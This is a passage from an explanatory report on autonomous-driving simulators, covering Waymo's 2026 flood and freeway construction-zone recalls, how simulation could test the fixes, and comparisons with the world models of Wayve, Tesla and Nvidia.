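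The last row comes from a real case. On the morning of 18 November 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water, blocking one of the few passable lanes and making the traffic jam worse (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). The car would have satisfied a rule that only required it to stop. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith had already objected to this kind of stop after San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, when Waymo cars halted in junctions and traffic lanes. Automated-driving standards use "minimal risk condition" to mean the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for that state, so that merely stopping in a live lane would not be enough.

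A fuller test could cover four speeds, five depths, still or flowing water, day or night, and a following car or none, for a total of 160 combinations. If the car passed all 20 runs of one combination, engineers could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 14% of the time in those conditions. Getting that figure below 1% for every combination would take 299 clean runs of each, or almost 48,000 in total. At 30 seconds a run, that is about 400 hours of simulated driving. The runs of each combination would also have to differ, for example in the shape of the road or the timing of the rain, or they would only repeat the same test.

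It is unclear whether the World Model could stage this test on its own. Engineers can request a flood in a text prompt, but Waymo has not mentioned a way to set the water's depth or the current's speed. Engineers could work out the correct waterline from a map and discard generated scenes that don't match it. A conventional simulator can set the depth exactly, though its water may look less realistic in the sensor data.

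### Waymo's account and its critics'

Waymo presents the incident as a narrow fault that it dealt with promptly. The company called the handling of impassable water "an area of improvement" and said the problem was limited to faster roads, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The filing shows that Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day, which supports its claim of promptness. Nobody was injured.

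The evidence that the fault was narrow is weaker. On 20 May, a month after the restrictions took effect, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour, and several Waymo cars got into trouble. *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, includes an account by Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the paper who was riding in one of them. Her car got stuck three times, first while trying to pull over in a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road "at normal speed", she said, and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while other cars got through in the shallower one.

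If Knudsen judged the speed correctly, this was a different failure from the one in the recall. A car that doesn't slow down has probably either missed the water or mistaken it for a puddle. Realistic generated floods would be more useful for finding that kind of mistake than the one in Waymo's filing. The restrictions were also not aimed at places like a church car park, which is not a higher-speed road. But this is one passenger's account, without the car's data. Knudsen also said that a remote agent reversed the car manually, but Waymo told AJC that its cars can't be driven remotely and that its staff can only suggest manoeuvres.

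Waymo said the Atlanta storm was unpredicted and the streets flooded before any flash flood advisory went out. It added that it uses other inputs besides such alerts, that only one car needed recovery, and that "a handful" of others had been held up. The explanation is plausible, but it shows a weakness in the interim remedy, which works only if Waymo knows where flooding is likely. San Antonio had official warnings, so restrictions based on the weather might well have kept the car away. Those restrictions would not help with a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to one.

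The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* says more bluntly that "the software patch didn't work". Waymo's measures did fail to keep its cars out of the water in Atlanta. But the article describes them as a patch from less than two weeks earlier, whereas Waymo's filing describes operating restrictions and map changes that were already a month old. The failure in Atlanta therefore provides little evidence about whether a change to the driving software would work, since Waymo was still developing one.

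Amy Witherite, a lawyer whose Texas firm represents people injured in crashes, wants regulators to make companies demonstrate safe driving in bad weather before they expand into new cities. Witherite Law Group's *Time to Put the Brakes on Waymo* calls the technology "clearly not ready for rain". Her firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and one can't tell from a few flooded cars how Waymo compares with human drivers, who also drive into floods. But her demand doesn't depend on that comparison, and Waymo could meet part of it by publishing a test like the one above, including the failures.

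For now, Waymo's main protection against severe flooding is to take its cars off the road. It suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston because of the May storms, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), and San Antonio was still without rides when Atlanta's resumed. On the morning of the Oak Street incident, Waymo had already reduced its San Francisco fleet because of the forecast, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., after cars had stalled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Five days later, it paused service before the rain arrived. St. Clair (2026) reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that the company had agreed to this because heavy rain and unusually high tides were forecast. These pauses keep passengers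 out of deep water, but they also give Waymo fewer chances to learn on the road whether its cars now stop for flooded roads.

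## The freeway construction zones, May to November 2026

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the problem on 20 April, the day a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had changed its operations to handle closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active roadworks. Waymo gave this account to NHTSA in June.

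Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Passengers in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami lost their freeway rides for about ten weeks, half a year after Waymo first offered them to the public. On 8 June its Safety Board decided on a software recall of 3,871 vehicles, all fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) puts the number of incidents at 13, the six in Phoenix plus the seven in the Bay Area. There may have been more, because Waymo wrote that the board had considered "these and other events".

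Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to the amended report it sent NHTSA on 2 July. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the return of passengers on 29 July, about a month after the cars.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back all the traffic behind them, a procedure called a traffic break. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too, as Rivers reported. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state,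 effective 11 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The order became public on 17 November, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (2026).

Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November. According to Rivers's summary of the recall documents, Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before the order. The final remedy was still in development at the end of the month, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now. Also on 19 November, Waymo filed a separate recall over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault it had already corrected.

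Waymo said that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, but 11 is a small sample. Even if each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a crash, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of no crashes in 11 entries. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) gives the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but an average over all that driving is little evidence of the risk during a few minutes among roadworkers.

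### Missing the closure, or avoiding something else

In its June recall report, Waymo gave two reasons why a car might enter a construction zone at speed. The software might fail to recognise the zone, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo attributed the Phoenix incidents to cars that didn't recognise the closure. For the Bay Area it gave both reasons, joined by "and/or", and didn't say how many of the seven cars each reason applied to.

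The account of Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, fits the second reason. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which Slade also described the car driving through cones and swerving around large trucks. A closed lane often has a long stretch of empty road in it. If software calculating a path to avoid a truck gives the cones too little weight, it will rate that stretch as the safest place on the freeway.

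Engineers need realistic sensor data to test whether the software recognises a closure. A traffic cone 90 centimetres tall and 100 metres away spans about half a degree vertically. The illustrative lidar used for the elephant, with rows and columns 0.2 degrees apart, would hit it with two or three pulses. If the simulator makes the cone's reflective bands too bright, or adds a few points that a real scan wouldn't have, the software may pass a test that it would fail on the road. Ramp closure signs also have to be legible, which Genie 3 can't guarantee.

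To find out whether the software gives a closure enough weight, engineers mainly need realistic traffic. The truck has to move over at the right moment and respond plausibly when the Waymo car brakes. They can skip the cameras and lidar and simply tell the software that the lane is closed, as in the flood test without images. Combining the two methods helps to separate the faults:

| Lane beside the car | Truck moving into the car's path | How the software learns the lane's status | What it suggests if the car moves into that lane |
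|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | Simulated sensor data | It did not recognise the closure |
| Closed | No | The simulator tells it | It does not treat a closed lane as off limits |
| Closed | Yes | The simulator tells it | It gives avoiding the truck too much priority |
| Closed | Yes | Simulated sensor data | Either fault, or both |
| Open | Yes | Simulated sensor data | Nothing wrong, if the lane is clear |

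The open-lane test is needed because software that never changed lanes near cones would pass all the others. In the test with a truck and a known closure, the right response depends on the timing. If the car has room to brake, it should brake. If the truck leaves no room and nobody is working in the closed lane, driving between the cones may be better than a crash. Engineers have to decide which timings leave enough room to brake before they can score the software.

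### From a road failure to a set of tests

When a car makes a mistake on the road, its recording gives engineers a starting point that they don't have when simulating an encounter with an elephant. They usually reconstruct the incident, create variations of it, change the software, and then run both the new tests and the old ones. Waymo describes a similar development process, in which the Critic flags poor driving on real trips and the Simulator tests the corrected Driver.

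Log replay is enough for the first check on a recognition failure. Engineers run the new software on the recording and see whether it identifies the closure, and how early. This works because the recorded images are valid until the new software would have steered or braked differently. Replay can't show whether the car would then merge safely, so the next step is a closed-loop simulation that starts well before the mistake. It could start ten seconds before the cones, when a car doing 65 mph is 290 metres away.

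Before testing the new software, engineers should run the old version in the reconstruction. If it doesn't enter the closed lane there, the simulation has left out whatever caused the mistake, and a pass by the new version wouldn't show that the mistake was fixed. The old version may also fail only some of the time. If it enters the closed lane in one run out of ten, it has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so ten clean runs by the new version would be weak evidence of an improvement. The old version's chance of passing every run drops below 5% only at 29 runs.

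The variations matter because a fix can work on one closure and fail on the next. If all seven Bay Area cars came to the same roadworks, their recordings show seven approaches to the same layout of cones. In simulation, engineers could change the spacing of the cones, knock one over, hide the sign behind a truck, close a different lane, or add a work vehicle with flashing lights. They could also run each version with and without the closure already marked on the car's map, since plans change and crews sometimes start early.

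The World Model's language control could change the weather or the time of day in such a scene. Scene layout control could place the surrounding traffic, but Waymo's description of it covers road layout, traffic lights and road users, and does not mention cones or signs. Small errors in generated video would be a particular problem here. If cones stand 20 metres apart and one disappears during a rollout, the gap becomes 40 metres and can look like an entrance. If the simulated car drove through it, engineers would have to check that the cones had stayed in place before blaming the driving software.

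After the software is changed, rerunning the old tests shows whether the change has made anything else worse. The likely side effect here is too much caution. Freeways have many cones that don't close a lane, such as those stacked on the shoulder or carried on a truck. Suppose a car passes 1,000 harmless groups of cones for every real closure. If the new software mistakes 1% of them for a construction zone, the car will slow down needlessly ten times for every real closure. Sudden slowing on a freeway can cause a rear-end collision.

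Waymo's school bus recall may show how one goal can interfere with another. Its cars stopped for buses but then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. In describing the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo also mentioned features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests that a feature meant to keep the car from blocking others made it move when it should have waited. Testing either behaviour alone could have missed the problem.

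### What the June fix changed

The software update addressed both faults. According to Waymo's amended report, the update improved the recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down if they detected that they might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more when a car had entered a zone.

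Slowing down makes the remote help more useful. If a remote worker takes ten seconds to understand the situation and respond, the car travels 290 metres through the construction zone in that time at 65 mph, but only 112 metres at 25 mph.

The amended report contains nothing about how Waymo checked that the update worked. It gives no number of simulated runs, no test-track results and no comparison of the old and new software, so it is unclear whether Waymo tested the update in the World Model or any other simulator. Waymo began installing the update 29 days after the Bay Area incidents, and passengers returned to the freeways about six weeks later, which left time for further testing on the road.

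The incidents in October and November show that the fix was not good enough on the road. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the fix, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. It is unclear from these counts whether the fix had any effect, because the number of closures the cars passed is not given, and Waymo had more cars by the autumn. Mistakes also cluster, because the cars all run much the same software and several may meet the same closure in one night. The 13 earlier incidents happened on only three days.

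The recurrence also doesn't show which part of the process failed. As with the flood, Waymo may have tested the wrong scenes, used unrealistic ones or misjudged the results. The tests may also have been sound, and a later software release may have undone the improvement. Or the software may have needed a warning about a planned closure and not received it. The hardware could matter too. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, while the November recall also covers the sixth generation, which has different sensors. It isn't clear from the public accounts which cars were involved in the incidents.

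The fleet could also have regular incidents even if its failure rate in simulation were low. If it passed 5,000 freeway closures a week and entered one in 10,000 of them, there would be an incident every two weeks on average. By the rule of three, engineers would need 30,000 varied simulated closures without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000.

The traffic break on Interstate 280 is a separate problem from construction zones. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but a traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway, with no cones or signs, and the patrol cars that form the barrier are moving. A car could handle every fixed construction zone correctly and still try to overtake the patrol cars. Engineers would need separate tests for traffic breaks, in which the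 police cars respond when the Waymo car moves towards a gap.

### What the DMV requires

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The DMV will then review the corrective measures. The restriction will stay if the agency finds remaining deficiencies, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

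In these public statements, the DMV set no deadline, number of miles or maximum failure rate, and did not say whether simulation may count towards the evidence. The department has recently tightened its rules in general. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* mentions broader data reporting and "enhanced safety readiness criteria" for permits.

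There is a good case for accepting simulated tests as part of the evidence, because nobody can arrange thousands of police traffic breaks on a working freeway, and no regulator would want driverless cars to practise among roadworkers. But the DMV has already let Waymo back onto the freeways once after corrective measures that proved inadequate, so it would be reasonable to ask for proof that the simulator can find this kind of fault. Waymo could run the software its cars had in early November through reconstructions of the closures they entered and others they handled correctly. If the simulator is useful, the software should fail much more often in the first group. The engineers running the test shouldn't know in advance which closures belong to that group.

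Road testing can supply some of the rest. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Waymo said it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV's order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, so supervised testing in California still appears possible. A specialist will normally take over before the car reaches the cones, which protects the workers but means the test doesn't show what the car would have done. Counterfactual simulation can help by continuing the drive from the moment of the takeover as if the specialist had not intervened. The result would be more reliable than one from a wholly invented scene because the simulator only has to generate the last few seconds.

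### Elephants and traffic cones

One objection to the World Model, based on the construction zones, is that a tool for inventing exotic scenes addresses the wrong problem. Waymo introduced the model with simulations of an elephant, a tornado and other events that its cars might never meet, but its freeway service then had trouble with cones and closure signs. Construction zones are common, and Waymo must have many recordings of them.

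Suppose a car comes to a freeway closure once every 1,000 miles and wrongly enters one in 5,000 of them, or one failure every 5 million miles. Suppose also that it meets something as strange as an elephant once every billion miles and mishandles it half the time, or one failure every 2 billion miles. Closures would then cause 400 times as many failures, even though the car is far worse at handling elephants. Unless each elephant failure does several hundred times as much harm, engineers should work on closures first.

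Engineers can also use a controllable simulator to vary ordinary scenes. Each element of a construction zone is familiar, but a particular combination may not be. Suppose one closure in 50 has a misleading cone layout, a truck moves over at the critical moment in one approach in 50, and an emergency vehicle is nearby in one in 20. If these are independent, all three coincide at one closure in 50,000. With a closure every 1,000 miles, that is once in 50 million miles, so Waymo's whole fleet would have met this combination only about four times by February 2026. In a simulator, engineers can stage such rare combinations as often as they like.

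This is a good argument for simulation, but a weaker one for building a simulator on Genie 3. Engineers were already using Carcraft to make thousands of variations of a single encounter in 2017, and scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting would keep the cones exactly where they stood. For the fault in which a car gives too much priority to avoiding a truck, generated images may add nothing. General video is more likely to help with recognition, because it shows what unusual barriers, improvised signs and flashing lights in heavy rain look like. How much it helps depends on how often Waymo's cars fail because a closure looks unfamiliar, and we can't tell that even for the seven cars in May, because Waymo wrote "and/or".

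## Wayve's and Tesla's driving world models

Wayve and Tesla train their simulators on driving footage, and neither company has mentioned starting from a general video model such as Genie 3. Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for carmakers, has published the design of one of its world models in detail. Tesla has demonstrated a simulator in conference talks but has released almost no measurements of it. If driving footage alone is enough to build a good simulator, Genie 3 helps Waymo less than Waymo's elephant clip suggests.

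### How GAIA-2 generates video

Wayve calls its series of world models GAIA. The first version, from 2023, learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London, according to *Wayve* (2026), an unofficial compilation of the company's research. This version predicted video piece by piece, as a language model predicts words. The second version, described in *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), instead generates several camera views together by removing noise.

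GAIA-2 first compresses the video with an encoder that uses 64 numbers to describe each block of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames. Each block contains 24,576 colour values, so this makes the video 384 times smaller. A decoder later turns the numbers back into pictures. Similar systems typically use blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so GAIA-2 has far fewer blocks to process, but each covers more of the scene. The images are 960 pixels wide, so if a camera has a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 100 metres away is about 14 pixels high, and a traffic cone at that distance is about half as high. Either can fit inside one block, whose 64 numbers must also describe the object's surroundings.

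A network with 8.4 billion parameters generates new video in this compressed form. Like HelloWorld, it starts with random noise and removes it in steps, 50 in this case. It works on 48 frames from up to five cameras at once, which helps a van that leaves the front view enter the side view in the right place. During training, 70% of the exercises were to generate a scene from nothing, 20% to continue a recorded one, and 10% to fill in a masked area. Engineers can use the model for all three tasks, for example to insert a cyclist into an existing video. They can also add some noise to a real video and remove it under different instructions, which can turn a sunny drive into a snowy one while keeping the car's path.

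For longer videos, the model continues from the last three compressed steps, so errors can accumulate as they do in Genie 3. The compression also limits how quickly a closed-loop simulation could respond. Each compressed step covers eight frames and takes one set of driving actions. At 25 frames a second, a step lasts about a third of a second, in which a car at 65 mph travels 9 metres. If the driving software brakes partway through a step, the effect can't appear until the next one. In long videos, the decoder also uses later steps to smooth the motion, but in a closed loop those steps haven't been generated yet.

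### What engineers can control

Russell and colleagues gave the model several kinds of input:

- **The car's motion:** its speed and the curvature of its path.
- **Other road users:** 3D boxes that give each one's position, size, direction and category. Object-detection software produced the boxes for the training data.
- **The setting:** the country, weather, time of day, speed limit, lanes, crossings, type of junction and state of the traffic lights.
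- **The cameras:** their focal length, lens distortion, position on the vehicle and frame rate.
- **Text or a picture:** a numerical code from CLIP, a model that gives similar codes to images and the captions that match them. The team trained GAIA-2 with codes for images, and engineers can substitute the code for a written phrase.
- **A recorded situation:** a code from Wayve's own driving model that summarises, for instance, an overtaking manoeuvre, from which GAIA-2 can generate variations.

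The car's speed and curvature vary over a wide range, so the team puts them on a logarithmic scale:

*f*(*y*) = sign(*y*) · ln(1 + *s*|*y*|) / ln(1 + *s*|*y*_max|),

where *y* is the speed or curvature, *y*_max its largest value and *s* a scaling factor. A freeway bend with a radius of 1 kilometre has only 1% of the curvature of a 10-metre turn, the tightest in the model's range. On the logarithmic scale it has 15%, which makes it easier for the model to distinguish a gentle bend from a straight road.

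The team hid each input 80% of the time during training, so the model learned to fill in whatever engineers leave out. Russell and colleagues report that when the team specified only that a stationary car starts to move, the model generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. When the team specified that the car slows to a stop, the model generated a London taxi ahead of it.

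This is useful for creating varied training scenes, but it could hide mistakes in a test. If driving software pulled away at a red light, a model that had learned to associate moving cars with green lights might turn the light green. If the software braked for no reason, the model might add a taxi. The model was less constrained than usual in the team's two examples because it had no recorded video to continue from. Engineers can also set the traffic light themselves, but they would have to guard against every other change that could make the software's action look right.

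The team also gave the model real frames and a command to steer into oncoming traffic, without specifying a speed. In the generated video, the car slows as it veers across the road, and an oncoming vehicle swerves to avoid it. Log replay can't produce that reaction. However, Wayve's recordings presumably contain few real examples of such encounters, so the video is weak evidence of what an oncoming driver would do.

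For unusual scenes, engineers can strengthen the effect of the instructions. The network makes one prediction with the instructions, *c*, and one without them, *u*, then combines them, usually as *u* + *w*(*c* − *u*). When *w* is 1, the result is *c*. The team uses values of *w* from 2 to 20 for difficult scenes, and can apply the extra strength only where particular road users should appear.

### GAIA-2's training data and results

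Wayve's training data consists of about 25 million two-second clips recorded in the UK, the US and Germany between 2019 and 2024, or nearly 14,000 hours if none overlap. Wayve used three models of car and two types of van, each with five or six cameras, and changed the camera positions over the years, which helped the model learn to handle different arrangements. The team balanced combinations of conditions as well as individual ones, because a dataset with plenty of snow and night driving could still contain little snow at night. They also excluded some areas from the training data and evaluated the model there.

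Russell and colleagues published mostly example videos. They also generated 1,024 samples, compared their general appearance and motion with those of real video, and checked how well the generated road users matched the boxes. All the measures improved during training, but none of them tests whether driving software would behave the same way in a generated scene as in a real one. The team did not compare GAIA-2 with other models. They acknowledge that long or complex scenes sometimes become inconsistent and that generating video at close to real-time speed takes a lot of computation. They also want more training data on rare and dangerous events, especially those involving people.

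### GAIA-3 and testing

Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025, mainly as a tool for evaluating driving software. It has 15 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). The data came from nine countries, according to *Wayve*, but Wayve's driving software learned from recordings in more than 70, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor. The simulator may therefore be less reliable in some of the places where Wayve wants to use the software.

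With GAIA-3, engineers can change the car's path in a recorded drive while keeping everything else consistent, according to He and colleagues. Wayve calls this "world-on-rails", which suggests that other road users keep to their recorded paths. If so, it solves only one of log replay's two problems. The camera images would match the car's new position, but the oncoming car in the earlier left-turn example would still not brake. Fixed traffic does allow fair comparisons between versions of the driving software.

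According to *Wayve*, GAIA-3 can also turn recorded drives into head-on or side-on collisions and generate scenes modelled on standard crash-avoidance tests. It can recreate a set of tests as another vehicle's cameras would have recorded them. Wayve needs sample footage from the other vehicle for this, but the footage doesn't have to be of the same drives. This ability matters more to Wayve than to Waymo because Wayve works with several carmakers, which put their cameras in different places.

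James reports that early studies found simulated results close to real ones, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell to a fifth of its previous level. The article gives no data for the first claim and no starting rate for the second, so the rate could have fallen from 50% to 10%, which would still leave many unusable scenes, or from 5% to 1%. Rejection can also bias a test. If the model makes most of its errors in crowded scenes, discarding the flawed ones leaves mainly easy traffic.

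Wayve and Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick, are working on how to judge simulators in a project called DriveSafeSim. Zenzic, a British organisation that supports self-driving projects, lists a "Fidelity Assurance Framework" among the project's aims. The framework would assess a simulator's realism across driving conditions and vehicle behaviour.

Wayve does not appear to have announced a successor to GAIA-3 by early December 2026. Its software has begun driving members of the public in supervised rides with Uber in London, which Wayve (2026) announced on 3 September.

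### Tesla's learned simulator

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the company's simulator in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), presented at a computer-vision conference in June 2026. He said one large network drives the car, using camera video, sound, navigation data and the car's motion to produce the next steering and acceleration commands. If *s* is the state of the scene and *a* is the car's action, the driving network computes *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ). The simulator then computes the next state from the previous state and the action, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Connecting the two creates a closed loop.

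Tesla can train both networks on the same recordings, because each recording contains camera images, the action that followed and the images that came next. The simulator generates eight camera views. In one of Elluswamy's clips, passing vehicles move from one camera's view to the next without obvious breaks.

Elluswamy also showed two kinds of test. The first recreated a real night drive in which a Tesla had gone too close to a pedestrian walking a dog and the person in the car had intervened. When Tesla ran newer software in the simulation, the car left more room. In the second, Tesla altered an uneventful freeway recording so that a vehicle on the right cut in front. Tesla can also use the simulator for reinforcement learning.

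The dog-walker clip is a good example of learning from a failure on the road, but Elluswamy did not say whether Tesla had also run the old software in the simulation to check that it repeated the mistake.

Tesla has publicly discussed a general world model since at least June 2023, when Elluswamy described one in part of his talk *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote* (2023). It does not appear to have published a technical report like Wayve's. In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy gave figures for Tesla's driving, including more than 10 billion miles on Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. He gave no figures for the simulator's size or errors, how long its scenes stay stable, or how often its results match real driving.

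Using the same data for both networks is efficient, but it can also give them the same gaps. Similarly, Waymo's Driver and Simulator could share the errors of the Waymo Foundation Model.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar

A simulator only needs to supply the data that the driving software uses. Tesla's software uses no lidar or radar, so its simulator doesn't have to generate point clouds, model reflectivity or missing laser returns, or keep a point cloud consistent with the video.

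The simulator still has to get shapes and distances right, because the driving software infers them from the images. If the simulator drew a stopped car 10% too small, software that judged distance by apparent size would place a car 40 metres away at about 44 metres. Lidar can help engineers find such errors even if the driving software never uses it. Wayve says it checks GAIA-3's scenes for consistency with lidar point clouds.

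Elluswamy says Tesla wants self-driving to be "scalable and affordable" everywhere. Cameras suit that aim because they are cheap enough to put in every car, and customers' cars then collect the kind of video Tesla's software needs. He showed 3D scenes that the software reconstructed from camera images alone, using Gaussian splatting, and called them geometrically correct, but he gave no error measurements. If they are correct, lidar adds less than its price would suggest.

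Most of Elluswamy's talk argued for a single network instead of separate modules for perception and planning. In one clip, a Tesla crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a giant puddle, a judgement he says programmers would struggle to write as a rule. This argument is about software design, and a single network could also use lidar.

Waymo argues that lidar and radar make up for the weaknesses of cameras, but the extra sensors make cars more expensive and simulation harder.

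Wayve falls between the two. It designed its software to work with several types of sensor so that it can license the software to almost any self-driving company, according to *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Reuters report. GAIA-2 generates only video, so when a carmaker adds radar or lidar, Wayve needs another way to test how the software uses it.

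The three companies' simulators compare as follows:

| | Waymo World Model | Wayve's GAIA-2 and GAIA-3 | Tesla's simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | General video through Genie 3, then driving data; amounts not published | GAIA-2: 25 million two-second driving clips; GAIA-3: ten times as much data | Recordings from Tesla's fleet; amount not published |
| Sensors produced | Cameras and lidar | Cameras (up to five views in GAIA-2) | Eight cameras |
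| What engineers can control | The car's actions, road layout, traffic lights, other road users, and text prompts | GAIA-2: the car's motion, other road users, road features, weather, cameras, text or images | The car's actions and, in one clip, another vehicle's path |
| What the company has published | A description and clips | GAIA-2: design, training method and some image measurements; GAIA-3: headline figures | Talks and clips |

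A regulator cannot tell from any of this whether one simulator is more trustworthy than another. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to evaluate a world model for safety-critical use.

### The case for a company's own driving data

A company's recordings from its own cars are made with the same cameras it needs to simulate. Engineers know each camera's lens and position on the car, and they can use the spacing between cameras to work out the scene's scale in metres. Internet videos usually come without camera details or a known scale, which is one reason the size of Waymo's elephant is uncertain.

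They also include the driver's actions, which the first Genie model had to infer from unlabelled video. GAIA-2 receives the recorded speed and curvature as numbers, so its training data links different amounts of braking or steering to the video that followed. A closed-loop simulator has to predict how the video changes with those actions.

Wayve's recordings also show how real traffic responds to its cars, such as whether another driver makes room when a Wayve car edges into a gap. General video includes films, games and clips that people shared because something unusual happened, so a model trained on it might make crashes too common or drivers too dramatic. A company's ordinary recordings have a more realistic mix of situations, although Wayve changed that mix when it balanced the training data.

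A large fleet also weakens the argument that rare events require general video. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would be expected 100 times in Tesla's 10 billion miles, but only twice in the miles Waymo had driven by February 2026. Elluswamy's clips from Tesla cars include sheep, chickens and geese on the road. According to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate Full Self-Driving*, the fleet generates 500 years of driving data a day. At that rate, it would match the hours in GAIA-2's training set in about five minutes. The cars still have to recognise an unusual event and send the recording to Tesla. An event that happens once in 100 billion miles would probably be missing from the data.

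Wayve has a much smaller collection, so it has more to gain from general video. GAIA-2 already makes some use of general images through CLIP. If an engineer typed "elephant", CLIP would supply a meaningful code, but the video generator wouldn't have learned to draw an elephant unless a Wayve car had filmed one.

Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving with further training, presumably on recordings from its own cars, so its method can also have the advantages of a company's own data: matching sensors, known actions and real traffic. The disagreement is about whether starting from general video adds useful knowledge or introduces lasting errors, such as the physics of video games.

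Engineers could test this by training two models on the same driving data, one from scratch and one starting from a general video model. As in the lidar test with a horse, they would keep some unusual object out of the driving data and compare each model's version of it with real recordings. They should do the same for ordinary braking, merging and traffic cones, where starting from a general video model might make the results worse. Waymo, Wayve and Tesla do not appear to have published such a comparison.

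## Nvidia's OmniDreams and other published driving simulators

OmniDreams, which Nvidia released in June 2026, is the closest published counterpart to the Waymo World Model. Nvidia also took a general video model, trained it further on driving and connected it to driving software in a closed loop. Unlike Waymo, it published the architecture, the amount of training data, test results, the code and the weights (the learned numbers needed to run the model). OmniDreams generates only camera video, so it doesn't show how to use what a model learned from video to generate lidar data.

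### Adapting Cosmos to driving

OmniDreams has 2 billion parameters and starts from Cosmos-Predict 2.5, part of Nvidia's Cosmos family of video models for robots and vehicles. The HelloWorld team also used Cosmos-Predict 2.5. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the driving data came from 15 countries, in one collection with 16,600 hours of video and another with 4,944 hours and more accurate labels for lanes and road users. Nvidia's team searched its recordings for rare weather, construction zones and similar conditions, and gave those clips extra weight.

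The model receives a starting camera image, a text prompt and what Nvidia calls a world-scenario map. This is a simple drawing of the scene from each camera's position, with coloured lines for lane markings and shaded boxes for vehicles. When the car steers left, the simulator moves the lines and boxes to where they would now appear, and OmniDreams turns the drawing into a realistic picture. A conventional program therefore works out the geometry and the video model supplies the appearance, whereas Genie 3 has to produce both from a key press.

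The drawing also reduces the need for memory. The single-camera version of OmniDreams directly uses only the first frame and the last 24 frames, which cover 0.8 seconds at 30 frames a second. If a cyclist is hidden for longer than that, a box still marks the cyclist's position, but the cyclist may reappear in a different jacket.

Nvidia adapted the model in four main steps:

1. It trained Cosmos on driving video. For the four-camera version, it added connections between the cameras, because side and telephoto views from a car are rare in general video.
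2. It trained the model, which until then had generated a whole clip at once, to use only earlier frames, as a closed loop requires.
3. It taught the model to follow the drawings of lanes and road users.
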